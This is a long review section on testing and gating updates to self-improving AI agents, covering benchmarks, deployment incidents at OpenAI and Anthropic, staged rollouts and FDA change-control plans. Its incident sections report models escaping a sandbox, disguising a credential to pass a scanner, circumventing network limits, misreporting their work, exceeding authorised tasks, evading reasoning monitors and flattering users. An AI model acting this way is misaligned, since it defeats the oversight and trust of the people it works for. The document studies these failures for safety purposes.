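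The researchers ran agents with and without this system on office-style app tasks, command-line work and customer service. They used four commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, for a total of 16 comparisons. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the gate approved 1,244. Replays settled about 800 of these decisions. In 211 cases, the rule fixed the failure that prompted it but made a protected result worse. These 211 rules were a third of those that fixed their original failure in a replay. A gate that checked only the original failure would have approved all 211.

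Chance probably accounts for some of the 211. The gate compares each replay with the old recording, not with a fresh run of the agent without the rule, so even an unchanged agent would tend to do better on the old failures and worse on the protected sessions. The researchers didn't measure how often repeated replays give the same verdict. But two protected sessions are very few, and some approved rules surely did damage elsewhere.

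The average task score was higher with the system in all 16 comparisons, although only two of the differences were clear enough to rule out chance on their own. In the larger of these two, Claude Sonnet 5's score on retail customer service rose from 0.669 to 0.701. The consistent increases suggest a small real benefit, even allowing for the tasks that the comparisons share.

But the benefit may not come from the gate. The comparison agent wrote no rules, so the experiment measures the effect of the whole system, including the warnings it gives an agent during a task. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test the same rules adopted without a gate. On the command-line tasks, where replays were impossible, the system monitored the next three sessions instead and rejected no rules. Average scores still rose there, but with only ten tasks, the increases could easily be due to chance.

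The system increased total spending by 72%. It also made the agents take 1.7 to 7 times as long, mainly because they had to wait for a check after every turn. A shop could avoid the delay by testing rules overnight, but its agent would then not get a useful correction until the next day.

Approving good rules one at a time didn't always produce a good collection. With GPT-5.6 Luna on the app tasks, the agent began 1.7 points ahead of its counterpart without rules and ended 1.6 points behind, while the average number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. This happened even though every rule had passed the approval test. The additional check, which replays old cases with all rules active, missed the decline because it flags only drops of at least 5 points on recorded failures, and this loss was small and spread over many tasks. The rules may have contradicted each other, or there may have been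 too many for the agent to use well.

### EvoPathBench

None of these studies reports how its rejected updates performed on fresh cases. ZayxShawn scored the rejected edits but gives false-approval rates only for the edits that a rule kept. Part of Lin and colleagues' work on EvoPathBench, a benchmark released in September 2026, reports results for rejected candidates too, which makes it the most direct test of whether gates pick the right updates. Their agents trade in a simulated market based on real price data and run on two large recent models, Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3.

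The benchmark contains 1,800 *streams*, each a sequence of five trading episodes. After every episode, the agent may revise its memory or skills, but the model's weights never change. The streams are divided equally among six kinds of market, such as steady trends and sudden jumps, and three patterns of learning:

- The agent practises in one kind of market for all five episodes, which tests whether it learns something that carries over to new cases.
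- It spends two episodes in one kind of market and three in others, which tests whether it retains what it learned first.
- It spends three episodes learning a relationship and two in which the relationship is reversed, which tests whether it gives up an outdated rule.

Lin and colleagues freeze a copy of the agent's memory or skills before the first episode and after each of the five, and test each copy on hidden episodes. They never show the agent the results. A second agent goes through the same stream without learning, so the researchers can subtract changes that would have happened anyway.

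To study approval, the researchers had an agent propose revised skill documents at each step. An open rule adopted a candidate without safeguards. A stricter rule required improvement on validation episodes and limited losses on them. The researchers then tested the current document and every candidate, whether adopted or rejected, on unseen episodes.

| Result | Open rule | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
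| Validation agreed with unseen episodes | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| Adopted updates that helped on unseen episodes | 9.3% | 29.5% |
| Helpful candidates that the rule selected | 52.9% | 41.9% |
| Share of the possible gain achieved | 69.0% | 47.2% |
| Harmful approvals | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Better candidates missed | 0% | 16.5% |

The safeguards halved harmful approvals but missed a better candidate 16.5% of the time. Under both rules, validation results were poor predictors of the unseen results. If every candidate were either better or worse than the current document, with no ties, a coin toss would match the unseen results half the time.

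These experiments provide little evidence of how well a gate would do with a large audit set that nothing in the modification path had learned from. The agent had seen at most five episodes, and market results are noisy. The benchmark methods that validate their updates draw the validation cases from the agent's own training experience, so these gates approve updates on a small development set. PACE and RSEA also reuse their test cases from round to round.

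The experiments do show that better candidate updates aren't enough to improve the agent. When the agent wrote four candidates instead of one, the best of the four was better than the single candidate, but the agent's results on transfer episodes got much worse. With more candidates to choose from, the approval rule had more chances to pick one that did well only on the validation episodes.

### Choosing better or approving less

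Lin and colleagues conclude that the safeguards helped mainly by letting fewer updates through. Agreement between results on validation and unseen episodes stayed about the same, so validation was no better a basis for choosing updates.

Comparing a gate with one that rejects the same number of updates at random would settle the question. None of these studies did that, but the EvoPathBench figures allow a rough estimate. Adding safeguards lowered the adoption rate by 61 percentage points, so the agent adopted at most 39% as many updates as before. Rejecting that many at random would have reduced harmful approvals from 12.4% to about 5%, and the share of helpful candidates selected from 52.9% to about 21%. With the safeguards, the actual figures were 6.2% and 41.9%.

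On this estimate, the safeguards were no better than random rejection at stopping harmful updates, but about twice as good at keeping helpful ones. Most of the updates they rejected probably made little difference either way. The estimate is only suggestive, because it combines results from two separate comparisons and assumes that the harmful rate counts all decisions. Still, the share of adopted updates that helped rose from 9.3% to 29.5%, which is hard to explain if the safeguards only rejected more updates.

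Rejecting more updates can also help a lot by itself. Most updates in this experiment didn't help, and with safeguards the agent did better on both familiar and transfer episodes and forgot less. Rejecting more also helped in PACE when there was nothing worth approving, and in RSEA on WebShop. A gate of this kind limits the damage from bad proposals but does little to find good ones.

A team with such a gate may wrongly conclude that its agent has stopped finding improvements. The team can check for this by including updates it already knows are good among the agent's proposals. For example, it could remove a useful rule from a copy of the agent and see whether the gate approves that rule as a new proposal. Repeating this with rules that help by different amounts would show roughly how large a gain has to be for the gate to approve it. Submitting only bad updates, as Soni does to test his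 checker, would not reveal a gate that rejects everything.

### Familiar cases, new cases and the worst tenth

Lin and colleagues also used the benchmark to compare complete methods for improving an agent's skills. The table shows each method's scores, which are based on trading returns, relative to the agent that never learns. Lower is better in the two columns on forgetting.

| Method | Familiar cases | Transfer cases | Average forgetting | Forgetting in the worst tenth |
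|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillBoost | +1.60 | +0.54 | −0.21 | −1.66 |
| Trace2Skill | +0.82 | +0.29 | −0.48 | −3.14 |
| SkillOpt | +0.76 | −0.27 | +0.53 | +5.20 |
| SkillGrad | +0.56 | −0.38 | −0.22 | −2.11 |
| SkillX | +0.25 | −0.09 | −0.66 | −5.11 |

All five methods helped on cases like those the agent had practised, but three did harm when the presentation or the opponents changed. A team that tested only familiar cases would have approved all five.

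Only SkillBoost and SkillOpt test a revision's performance before adopting it. SkillOpt adopts any revision that raises the average on its validation cases. SkillBoost also limits how many of those cases may get worse, and it performed much better. This result fits the advice to check losses separately from gains, although the methods differ in other ways. Lin and colleagues also developed SkillBoost themselves, so a replication by another team would be useful.

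SkillOpt's forgetting would be easy to miss from a count of how often its performance on the earlier skill fell. That happened in 20.8% of tests, compared with 23.6% for the agent that never learned, whose score changed only by chance. But SkillOpt's losses were much larger when they occurred. The average loss, counting tests without a loss as zero, was 1.45 for SkillOpt and 0.93 for the other agent. In the worst tenth of outcomes, the average losses were 12.7 and 7.5, respectively.

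A shop could face the same situation if most updates didn't affect how its agent answered invoice questions, but one in ten ruined its ability to answer them. The low number of declines would look reassuring, and even the average loss might be small. Reporting the worst tenth alongside the average, as Lin and colleagues do, reveals this risk. However, estimating the worst tenth requires many update histories, and a company with a single deployed agent has only one. It could create more by running the same updates on several copies of the agent.

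The order of an agent's experience also matters. In a small test, Lin and colleagues gave agents the same five episodes in three different orders. Relative to the agent without learning, SkillOpt's final score was +5.6 in the original order and −3.9 in reverse, while SkillBoost's was −0.2 in the original order and +5.9 in reverse. Testing only one order would have given a misleading result for one method or the other.

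Repeating a test can also separate bad luck from a real weakness. The researchers froze one set of skills that SkillBoost had produced and ran it 50 times on each of two episodes. On the familiar episode, it beat the agent without learning in 43 runs, so a single run had a 14% chance of giving the wrong result. On the transfer episode, it lost in 48 runs, too many to blame on bad luck.

### When protection blocks a needed change

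SkillBoost's limit on losses became a problem when the market's rules changed. In one case that Lin and colleagues examined, the agent had learned how other traders' orders affected prices, and then the relationship reversed. SkillBoost wrote several new skill documents and tested them on earlier tasks and on one task from the changed market. The table shows three of these documents, with scores relative to using no saved skills.

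| Candidate | Earlier tasks | New task | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.7 | +3.4 | +0.3 |
| B | −2.9 | +12.1 | +0.8 |
| C | +5.3 | −8.9 | +1.7 |

SkillBoost rejected all three because each did worse on too many cases. Without that limit, it would have chosen C, which has the highest average but does badly in the current market. Considering only the two most recent tasks would have favored B, which is by far the best on the new task.

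B may not be the right choice, since one good result could be luck and the market might change back. But the gate could not distinguish a loss that matters from one caused by dropping an obsolete rule. The shop has the same problem when it shortens its return period. None of the methods in EvoPathBench adapted reliably to a reversed rule, and the differences between them were no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

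### What other benchmarks measure

*SEAGym* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) turns existing benchmarks into a test of agents that revise their own prompts, tools and memory. The agent learns from 80 tasks, including command-line work and difficult questions in mathematics and physics. Frozen versions of the agent then attempt 35 validation tasks, 55 new tasks of the same kinds and 80 questions from computer science and engineering. Another set of tests checks whether the agent has lost earlier abilities.

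Of the three methods compared, only AHE, which can change almost everything around the model, improved on the validation tasks and both transfer sets. TF-GRPO, which learns by comparing groups of attempts at the same task, improved greatly on validation but failed to improve on at least one of the transfer sets. Some versions that were useful midway through training got worse later. SEAGym's forgetting score compares the agent with its original version, so it would not detect an ability that the agent gained during training and then lost.

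Xue, Ding and colleagues (2026) used *PAST-Bench* to test whether an agent's improvement comes from what it saved. They ran each later task once with access to the saved material and once without, in 26 scenarios with 204 episodes. With GLM-5.1, saved material raised the average score from 0.52 to 0.71. The gain was 0.36 on tasks where a correction had replaced outdated information, but only 0.09 on tasks that required repeating a procedure.

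They also checked the agents' records to see whether they had saved, found and used the right information. Two agent systems each gained 0.13, but the evidence that the gain came from the intended material was weaker for one of them. A gate could use this check to find updates that appear to work for the wrong reason.

Both benchmarks measure what agents learn, but neither tests a gate, the separate rule needed to decide what to keep. Tests of retention are less common than tests of improvement. Lin and colleagues reviewed six earlier benchmarks and judged that only SEAGym fully tests whether agents keep their earlier abilities, while PAST-Bench and EvoArena do so partially.

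Safety tests are even rarer. None of the four gate studies in this section judged updates on a separate safety set, and neither SEAGym nor PAST-Bench lists safety among its scored measures. Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution is an exception, as it includes tests against hidden instructions in emails and web pages. Lin and colleagues say they did not test for malicious instructions, privacy leaks or deliberate manipulation of the score.

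EvoPathBench imposes trading limits but deducts only one percentage point from the return for each distinct violation, so an agent that earns 3% by breaking one limit scores higher than an agent that earns 1% within the rules. A gate that approved updates by this score could reward behaviour that a safety set is meant to rule out. When Mao and colleagues measured usefulness and harm separately, many of their agents had become both more useful and more harmful. The gates tested here had no cases that would have revealed the increase in harm.

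## What deployed systems have shown

Developers' reports on live products describe updates that passed approval and then caused problems, and a few that testing or monitoring stopped. The reports can't show how often either happens, because a company has little reason to write about an update that went well or one that it quietly dropped, and it decides how much to disclose about the rest. The cases below also come from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

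### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a language model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including better use of memory, fresher data and a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

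OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company doesn't describe an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

Before release, OpenAI tested the model's mathematics, coding and conversation, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch focused on malicious users. Some experts who talked with the model thought its behaviour was slightly off. In an A/B test, which compares how users respond to different versions, the small group given the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to these users' response than to the experts' doubts and released the update.

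None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published principles for its models discourage it and its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The A/B test couldn't make up for this. Its signals included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that OpenAI had just added to training, and a model that has learned to please users will do well when users rate it.

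The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a few days could expose many of them to the faulty version.

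OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. Some of those impressions will be wrong and will delay good updates. A team can reduce these delays by quickly testing whether an impression is right. For this update, OpenAI could have written a few hundred conversations in which the user is mistaken and compared how often the old and new versions agreed with the user.

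### Faults in Anthropic's servers

A system can also get worse without any change to its model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces a decline in the quality of answers from Claude, the company's language model, to three faults in the infrastructure that runs it.

The first fault began on 5 August 2025, when a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests over its servers made the error more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests. The second fault, a misconfiguration, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third appeared when engineers rewrote the code that selects each token. They removed a workaround they thought was no longer needed, but it had been hiding a deeper bug that sometimes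 made the system discard the most probable token.

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, then releases them to small canary groups. These checks didn't show the problems users were seeing, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and still finishes the task. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

The routing error would have been hard to detect with an ordinary test. If Anthropic had run 1,000 cases through the live servers in early August, about eight would have gone to the wrong servers. Even if half of those had failed as a result, the score would have dropped by only 0.4 points, much less than it can vary by chance. A test on separate servers would have shown no drop.

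The fault also affected users unevenly, which averages hid. Once a request reached a wrong server, follow-up requests tended to go there too, so some users got one poor answer after another while others noticed nothing. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server during this period.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations users had complained about.

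Afterwards, Anthropic added a test for out-of-place characters to its release process, developed more sensitive evaluations, and decided to run quality tests continuously on its live servers. Continuous testing can catch faults that checking a hash of the model's weights can't, since the hash of Claude's weights would have matched throughout August.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic published a similar account in April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes another decline to three changes in the software around the model:

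| Change | In use | Result | Evidence before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent | Slightly lower intelligence, much shorter waits |
| Clearing old reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug cleared it on every later turn, and the agent became forgetful | Passed code reviews, automated tests and use by staff |
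| An instruction to keep replies short | 16 to 20 April | Worse coding | Several weeks of testing without a regression |

In the first case, the tests correctly showed a small loss. Anthropic judged that shorter waits were worth the loss, but many users disagreed. The company made the setting easier to find, but most users kept the default.

The reasoning bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a test suite that starts each task in a new session would never trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

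The instruction limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final reply. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the agent's instructions to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations or test cases it used, and among many results a few drops will usually appear by chance. But the drop appeared on both models, and removing one sentence has little downside, so reverting the instruction was reasonable even on weak evidence.

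The delay damaged users' trust. Fortune (2026) reported that several users had cancelled their subscriptions and that some felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints.

Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's standing instructions. It also wants more of its staff to use the exact version customers have. For any change that might make the agent less intelligent, it promised gradual rollouts and soak periods, in which the change stays in limited use before reaching everyone.

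The 2025 repairs couldn't have prevented these faults, because quality tests on live servers don't cover everything the product does with the model's answers. They may have helped with the diagnosis, though, since this time Anthropic could immediately rule out the servers.

### A model that worked for longer than its tests

Some faults appear only when an agent works on one task for a long time. In 2026, OpenAI gave staff limited access to a model it had designed to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports unwanted behaviour that the company's existing tests had not revealed.

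In one incident, a model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a public submission on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The sandbox prevented the public submission. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and made the submission. In another task, a security scanner detected a login credential and blocked the model, which then disguised the credential to get past the scanner.

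OpenAI was monitoring this limited use, so it noticed the behaviour and paused access. It then wrote tests based on the incidents and trained the model to retain its instructions better during long runs. Each step in such an incident can look acceptable on its own, so OpenAI also built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has examined it.

To test these safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI rated all those they missed as low in severity. That rating is questionable in at least one case, in which the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on the machine. The command had no effect only because it timed out, so the action was harmless in outcome but might not be rated harmless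 if attempts were graded.

A replay can also go well by chance, because the model may not repeat its earlier misbehavior. OpenAI restored limited internal access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks, but it didn't say how many sessions that covered.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September after internal tests. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. In some tests, it misreported what it had done, and it also tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

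Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the new version made progress on "model laziness", the tendency to slacken when a task gets difficult, and describes a trade-off between persistence and staying within authorised limits. OpenAI didn't let this gain offset the violations, which is what a gate with separate safety conditions requires. Jain gave no failure rates in the remarks that Rai and Mint quote, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI had set the limit in advance.

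On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) summarises the accompanying safety report. Both models were more likely to leave out obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this fault in a separate section and calls it "blocker deception". In early tests, both models were also worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to bypass their rules. OpenAI adjusted the limits on what the models refuse and said it was investigating the omissions.

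Inaccurate reporting had helped to stop GPT-6.1, but a decline in reporting didn't stop GPT-6.2. The decline may have been smaller this time, or OpenAI may have relied more on other safeguards. For example, before expanding internal use, it built a central system called Control Room that monitors the models' tasks and can halt them. If OpenAI had published its margin for this behaviour before testing, outsiders could check whether both versions had faced the same standard. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests, so its scores may be a less reliable guide to its behaviour in ordinary use.

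### Incidents as test cases

Both companies turned past failures into tests, as Anthropic advises other developers to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, informed by the attack on Hugging Face, of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

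However, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulation, according to Mint. The two results can both be correct because the tests covered different situations. A perfect score on a test drawn from one incident therefore shouldn't count as evidence about unauthorised actions in general.

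OpenAI found that improving the long-horizon model's performance on tests drawn from real incidents led to safer behaviour in later use. Tests used to improve a model belong in the development set, so the audit set needs different cases of the same kind of failure.

### From an offline pass to full release

Because tests miss faults like these, an update that passes should reach real users in stages. The first stage can be *shadow running*, in which the system sends a copy of each real request to the candidate and records its answer, but the customer receives only the incumbent's answer. The system must simulate or block any attempt by the candidate to issue refunds or change orders. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a related method, in which the company simulated deployment on internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, to forecast misbehaviour.

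Shadow running works best for evaluating a single reply. If the shop's candidate would offer the customer a replacement lamp but the incumbent tells her to post the broken one back, her next message responds to the incumbent, so the shop never learns whether she would have accepted the replacement.

Operators can answer that question with a canary release, because it sends the candidate's replies to real customers. To keep the release small, Lonkar suggests limiting the candidate's share of requests, its tool calls, its spending, and which customers, tools and data it can reach. The candidate must stay frozen during this stage too. Lonkar also suggests assigning each kind of change to a risk tier before testing, so that a change to financial permissions gets a smaller canary and stricter approval than a change of wording. He hasn't tried these procedures on a working agent.

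A small canary will often miss a rare fault. If the shop handles 10,000 conversations a month and gives the new rule to 5% of them, the canary covers 500. A fault that occurs once in 2,000 conversations then has about a 22% chance of appearing in the canary in the first month. Running the canary longer helps, as does including more of the conversations the update is likely to affect.

The canary also needs its own measures. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o measured how much people liked the replies, so a larger trial would probably have produced the same favourable result with more confidence. The shop could have staff read some canary conversations, and it could count how often customers come back with the same complaint.

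### When to stop

Before the canary starts, the shop should write down what will end it and who may do so. Some conditions, such as a single leaked address, can be absolute. Others, such as a rise in the share of conversations the agent passes to staff, need a statistical limit. If the shop checks such a limit every day, Lonkar requires a method that stays valid under repeated checking, as he does for extra test cases.

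An alert is useful only if it leads quickly to a stop. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model in training that was supposed to work offline got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had resumed training by mid-November, after cutting off the models' internet access. At the shop, software could suspend the agent's permission to spend money as soon as an alert arrives, and a person could then decide whether to restore it.

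Some monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. In a safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that models of this class could evade such monitors in adversarial tests, mostly when testers told them to try. It also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate restrictions overall. A stop condition is still more dependable when it relies on something the model doesn't write, such as the record of payments.

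### What a rollback can't undo

A *rollback* restores the earlier version. For a prompt, this may only require putting back the old text, but other updates require restoring more. Lonkar recommends keeping the old configuration together with the matching versions of its tools, its routing settings and any steps needed to convert stored data. Restoring the old instructions doesn't remove anything the candidate wrote to the agent's memory, so the shop also needs a copy of the memory from before the canary. It should rehearse the rollback to find any missing pieces before an emergency.

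Restoring the software doesn't reverse what it has already done. If the replacement rule sends 60 lamps to people who broke theirs on purpose, a rollback prevents further shipments but doesn't recover those lamps. The shop may be able to cancel an order that hasn't shipped or invoice a customer, steps Lonkar calls compensating actions, but it has no comparable remedy for a leaked address.

OpenAI quickly closed its long-horizon model's public GitHub submission, but other participants had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same benchmark. The submission revealed a harmless improvement in training methods, but closing it would have been just as ineffective if the information had been confidential.

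The shop should identify the actions it can't reverse before the canary begins. It could have staff approve every free replacement during the first weeks, or hold the orders until the evening so someone can cancel them. Either would make customers wait a little longer, and the shop can drop it if the rule works well.

### Measuring changes from outside

Customers who rent a model often have no say in when it changes and may not hear about it. OpenAI admitted that it hadn't announced the GPT-4o update in advance and that its release notes contained too little detail. Outsiders can look for changes by asking a model the same questions at different times, but the results are easy to misread.

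The best-known early comparison of deployed model versions is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, which tested the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. In the paper's first edition, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that the model had become less capable.

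Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, found simpler explanations. Every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. GPT-4 had mostly switched from one habitual answer to the other. The newer version had also started putting formatting marks around its programs, and the programming test counted those programs as failures even when the code was correct. This change was a problem for anyone whose software ran the output directly, but it didn't show a loss of programming ability. An outside test should therefore score format and correctness separately and include cases with different right answers.

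Government evaluators now compare successive models too, as the UK institute did with GPT-6 Astra. They mostly test major versions for dangerous capabilities, so they are unlikely to notice if a model gets worse at a routine task such as correcting invoices.

The shop can watch for that itself by running a small, fixed set of its own cases every night with the same instructions. It should send them through the service its agent uses. In 2025, Anthropic's routing error affected up to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests on the company's own platform, but at most 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and less than 0.0004% on Google's. A customer who tested Claude only through Google would have had almost no chance of noticing the error.

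## What regulators and developers require for updates

The shop can decide how much testing a new rule needs because its agent does not need a regulator's approval, but a company that sells diagnostic software to hospitals has much less freedom. Requirements for updates differ in which changes need new testing, which tests they specify, who holds the test data and who gives final approval.

### Approving a plan instead of each update

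The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most detailed rules, which cover medical devices that contain AI. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. Later changes generally require another submission, which is awkward for software that developers want to retrain every few months.

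In 2022, Congress authorised an alternative, the *predetermined change control plan*. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell a device, describing the changes it expects to make later and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can run those tests itself and make the changes without another submission.

The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The agency recommends a plan with three parts, which it explained at length in the edition this one replaced, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024):

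- The *description of modifications* lists each planned change, why the manufacturer wants it, and how the device should perform afterwards.
- The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it.
- The *impact assessment* covers the benefits and risks of each change, how one change affects another, and the effect of making them all.

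The FDA wants a manufacturer's update plan to list a small number of specific changes. The plan should state how often the manufacturer expects to update, whether software or a person will make each change, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The agency will consider plans for automatic updates, preferably with clear limits on what they can alter. Changing the plan generally requires a new submission, so a manufacturer can't relax its acceptance criteria after a candidate update fails.

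In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software monitors intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. It may release the new version if false alarms fall significantly and the share of real emergencies detected stays within a non-inferiority margin of the original device's. The manufacturer must show statistically that any loss in detection is within the margin, so a small measured loss isn't enough by itself, as in the shop's retention test.

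A plan covers only the improvements that someone foresaw. In another version of the example, retraining leaves both measures unchanged, but the model can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer would need a new submission to advertise this ability, because the plan included no method for testing predictions.

### Test data and comparisons under a plan

The FDA recommends *sequestering* test data, which means that the manufacturer cannot access them for software development. The plan should describe how the manufacturer will separate test cases from training cases as it collects them, and how it will prevent unauthorised access. Because the manufacturer still holds the data, this arrangement offers less independence than an outside custodian would.

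The agency doesn't forbid reusing test data, but a manufacturer that plans to do so should explain how it will avoid learning too much about the data and the results. The guidance sets no maximum number of uses and requires no specific statistical correction. A manufacturer could use one of the methods by Feng and colleagues, or retire the data after the first approval. A weaker plan might satisfy a reviewer who hasn't considered how much a series of verdicts can reveal about the data.

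If an update fails its tests, the manufacturer should record the failure and not deploy the update. It may retest if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan, such as somebody loading the wrong files. Retesting is sensible in that case, but a manufacturer that wants to retest has a reason to look for such a cause. The record of the first failure at least lets an inspector question the explanation.

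The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. Comparing it with the original guards against bio-creep, and comparing it with the last modified version can show whether an update has lost recent gains. But the margin in the alarm example applies only to the comparison with the original, so an update could undo later improvements and still pass. The manufacturer would need a second margin, against the last modified version, to block such an update.

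A similar safeguard applies between products. Manufacturers bring most AI devices to the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If a manufacturer has changed that existing device under a plan, the comparison must use the version from before those changes. The changed version can be used for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. This is somewhat like Lonkar's bridge test, in which the reference also changes only after a separate review.

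The recommended testing also covers retention. A manufacturer should check that an update preserves specifications it wasn't meant to change but might have affected, and that a gain in one measure, such as sensitivity, doesn't cause an unacceptable loss in another.

### How manufacturers use the plans

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan. The product, Fibresolve, helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The updated version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The developers also had to show that the new version was non-inferior to the previous one in subgroups of patients. The fixed targets guard against bio-creep, and the subgroup comparison can reveal losses that an overall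 average would hide.

Only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had such a plan, according to *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026), as reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Dabek and colleagues call this a possible missed opportunity and say that the barriers remain unidentified. Makers of the other 751 devices can still submit significant changes one at a time, so the figure doesn't show how often those devices change.

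Of the 43 plans, 90% reported a list of modifications, 83% reported a modification protocol, and 72% reported both along with an impact assessment and a plan for notifying users. Of the devices with a notification plan, 70% relied at least partly on changes to the label or instructions, while 30% used direct correspondence. A doctor who read the instructions when the hospital bought the software might not notice that they had changed.

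*Predetermined Change Control Plans* lists what the FDA recommends putting in the public summary, including the planned modifications, the testing methods and the performance an update must reach. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* scored the documentation of 34 radiology devices on an eight-point scale based on the FDA's guidance. The average score was 5, and scores ranged from 0 to 8, but a count of recommended elements is a poor measure of their quality. None of the public summaries included continuous performance monitoring or stated how much performance would have to drift before the company retrained its model. The companies may have given the FDA these details privately, but a hospital couldn't use the public summaries to compare two products on them.

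### Generative systems don't fit the plans easily

The Congressional Research Service reported in June 2026 that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, which produces text or other new content. Such a device can accept almost any question and vary its answer, so its maker would find it harder to list every change and its effects in advance.

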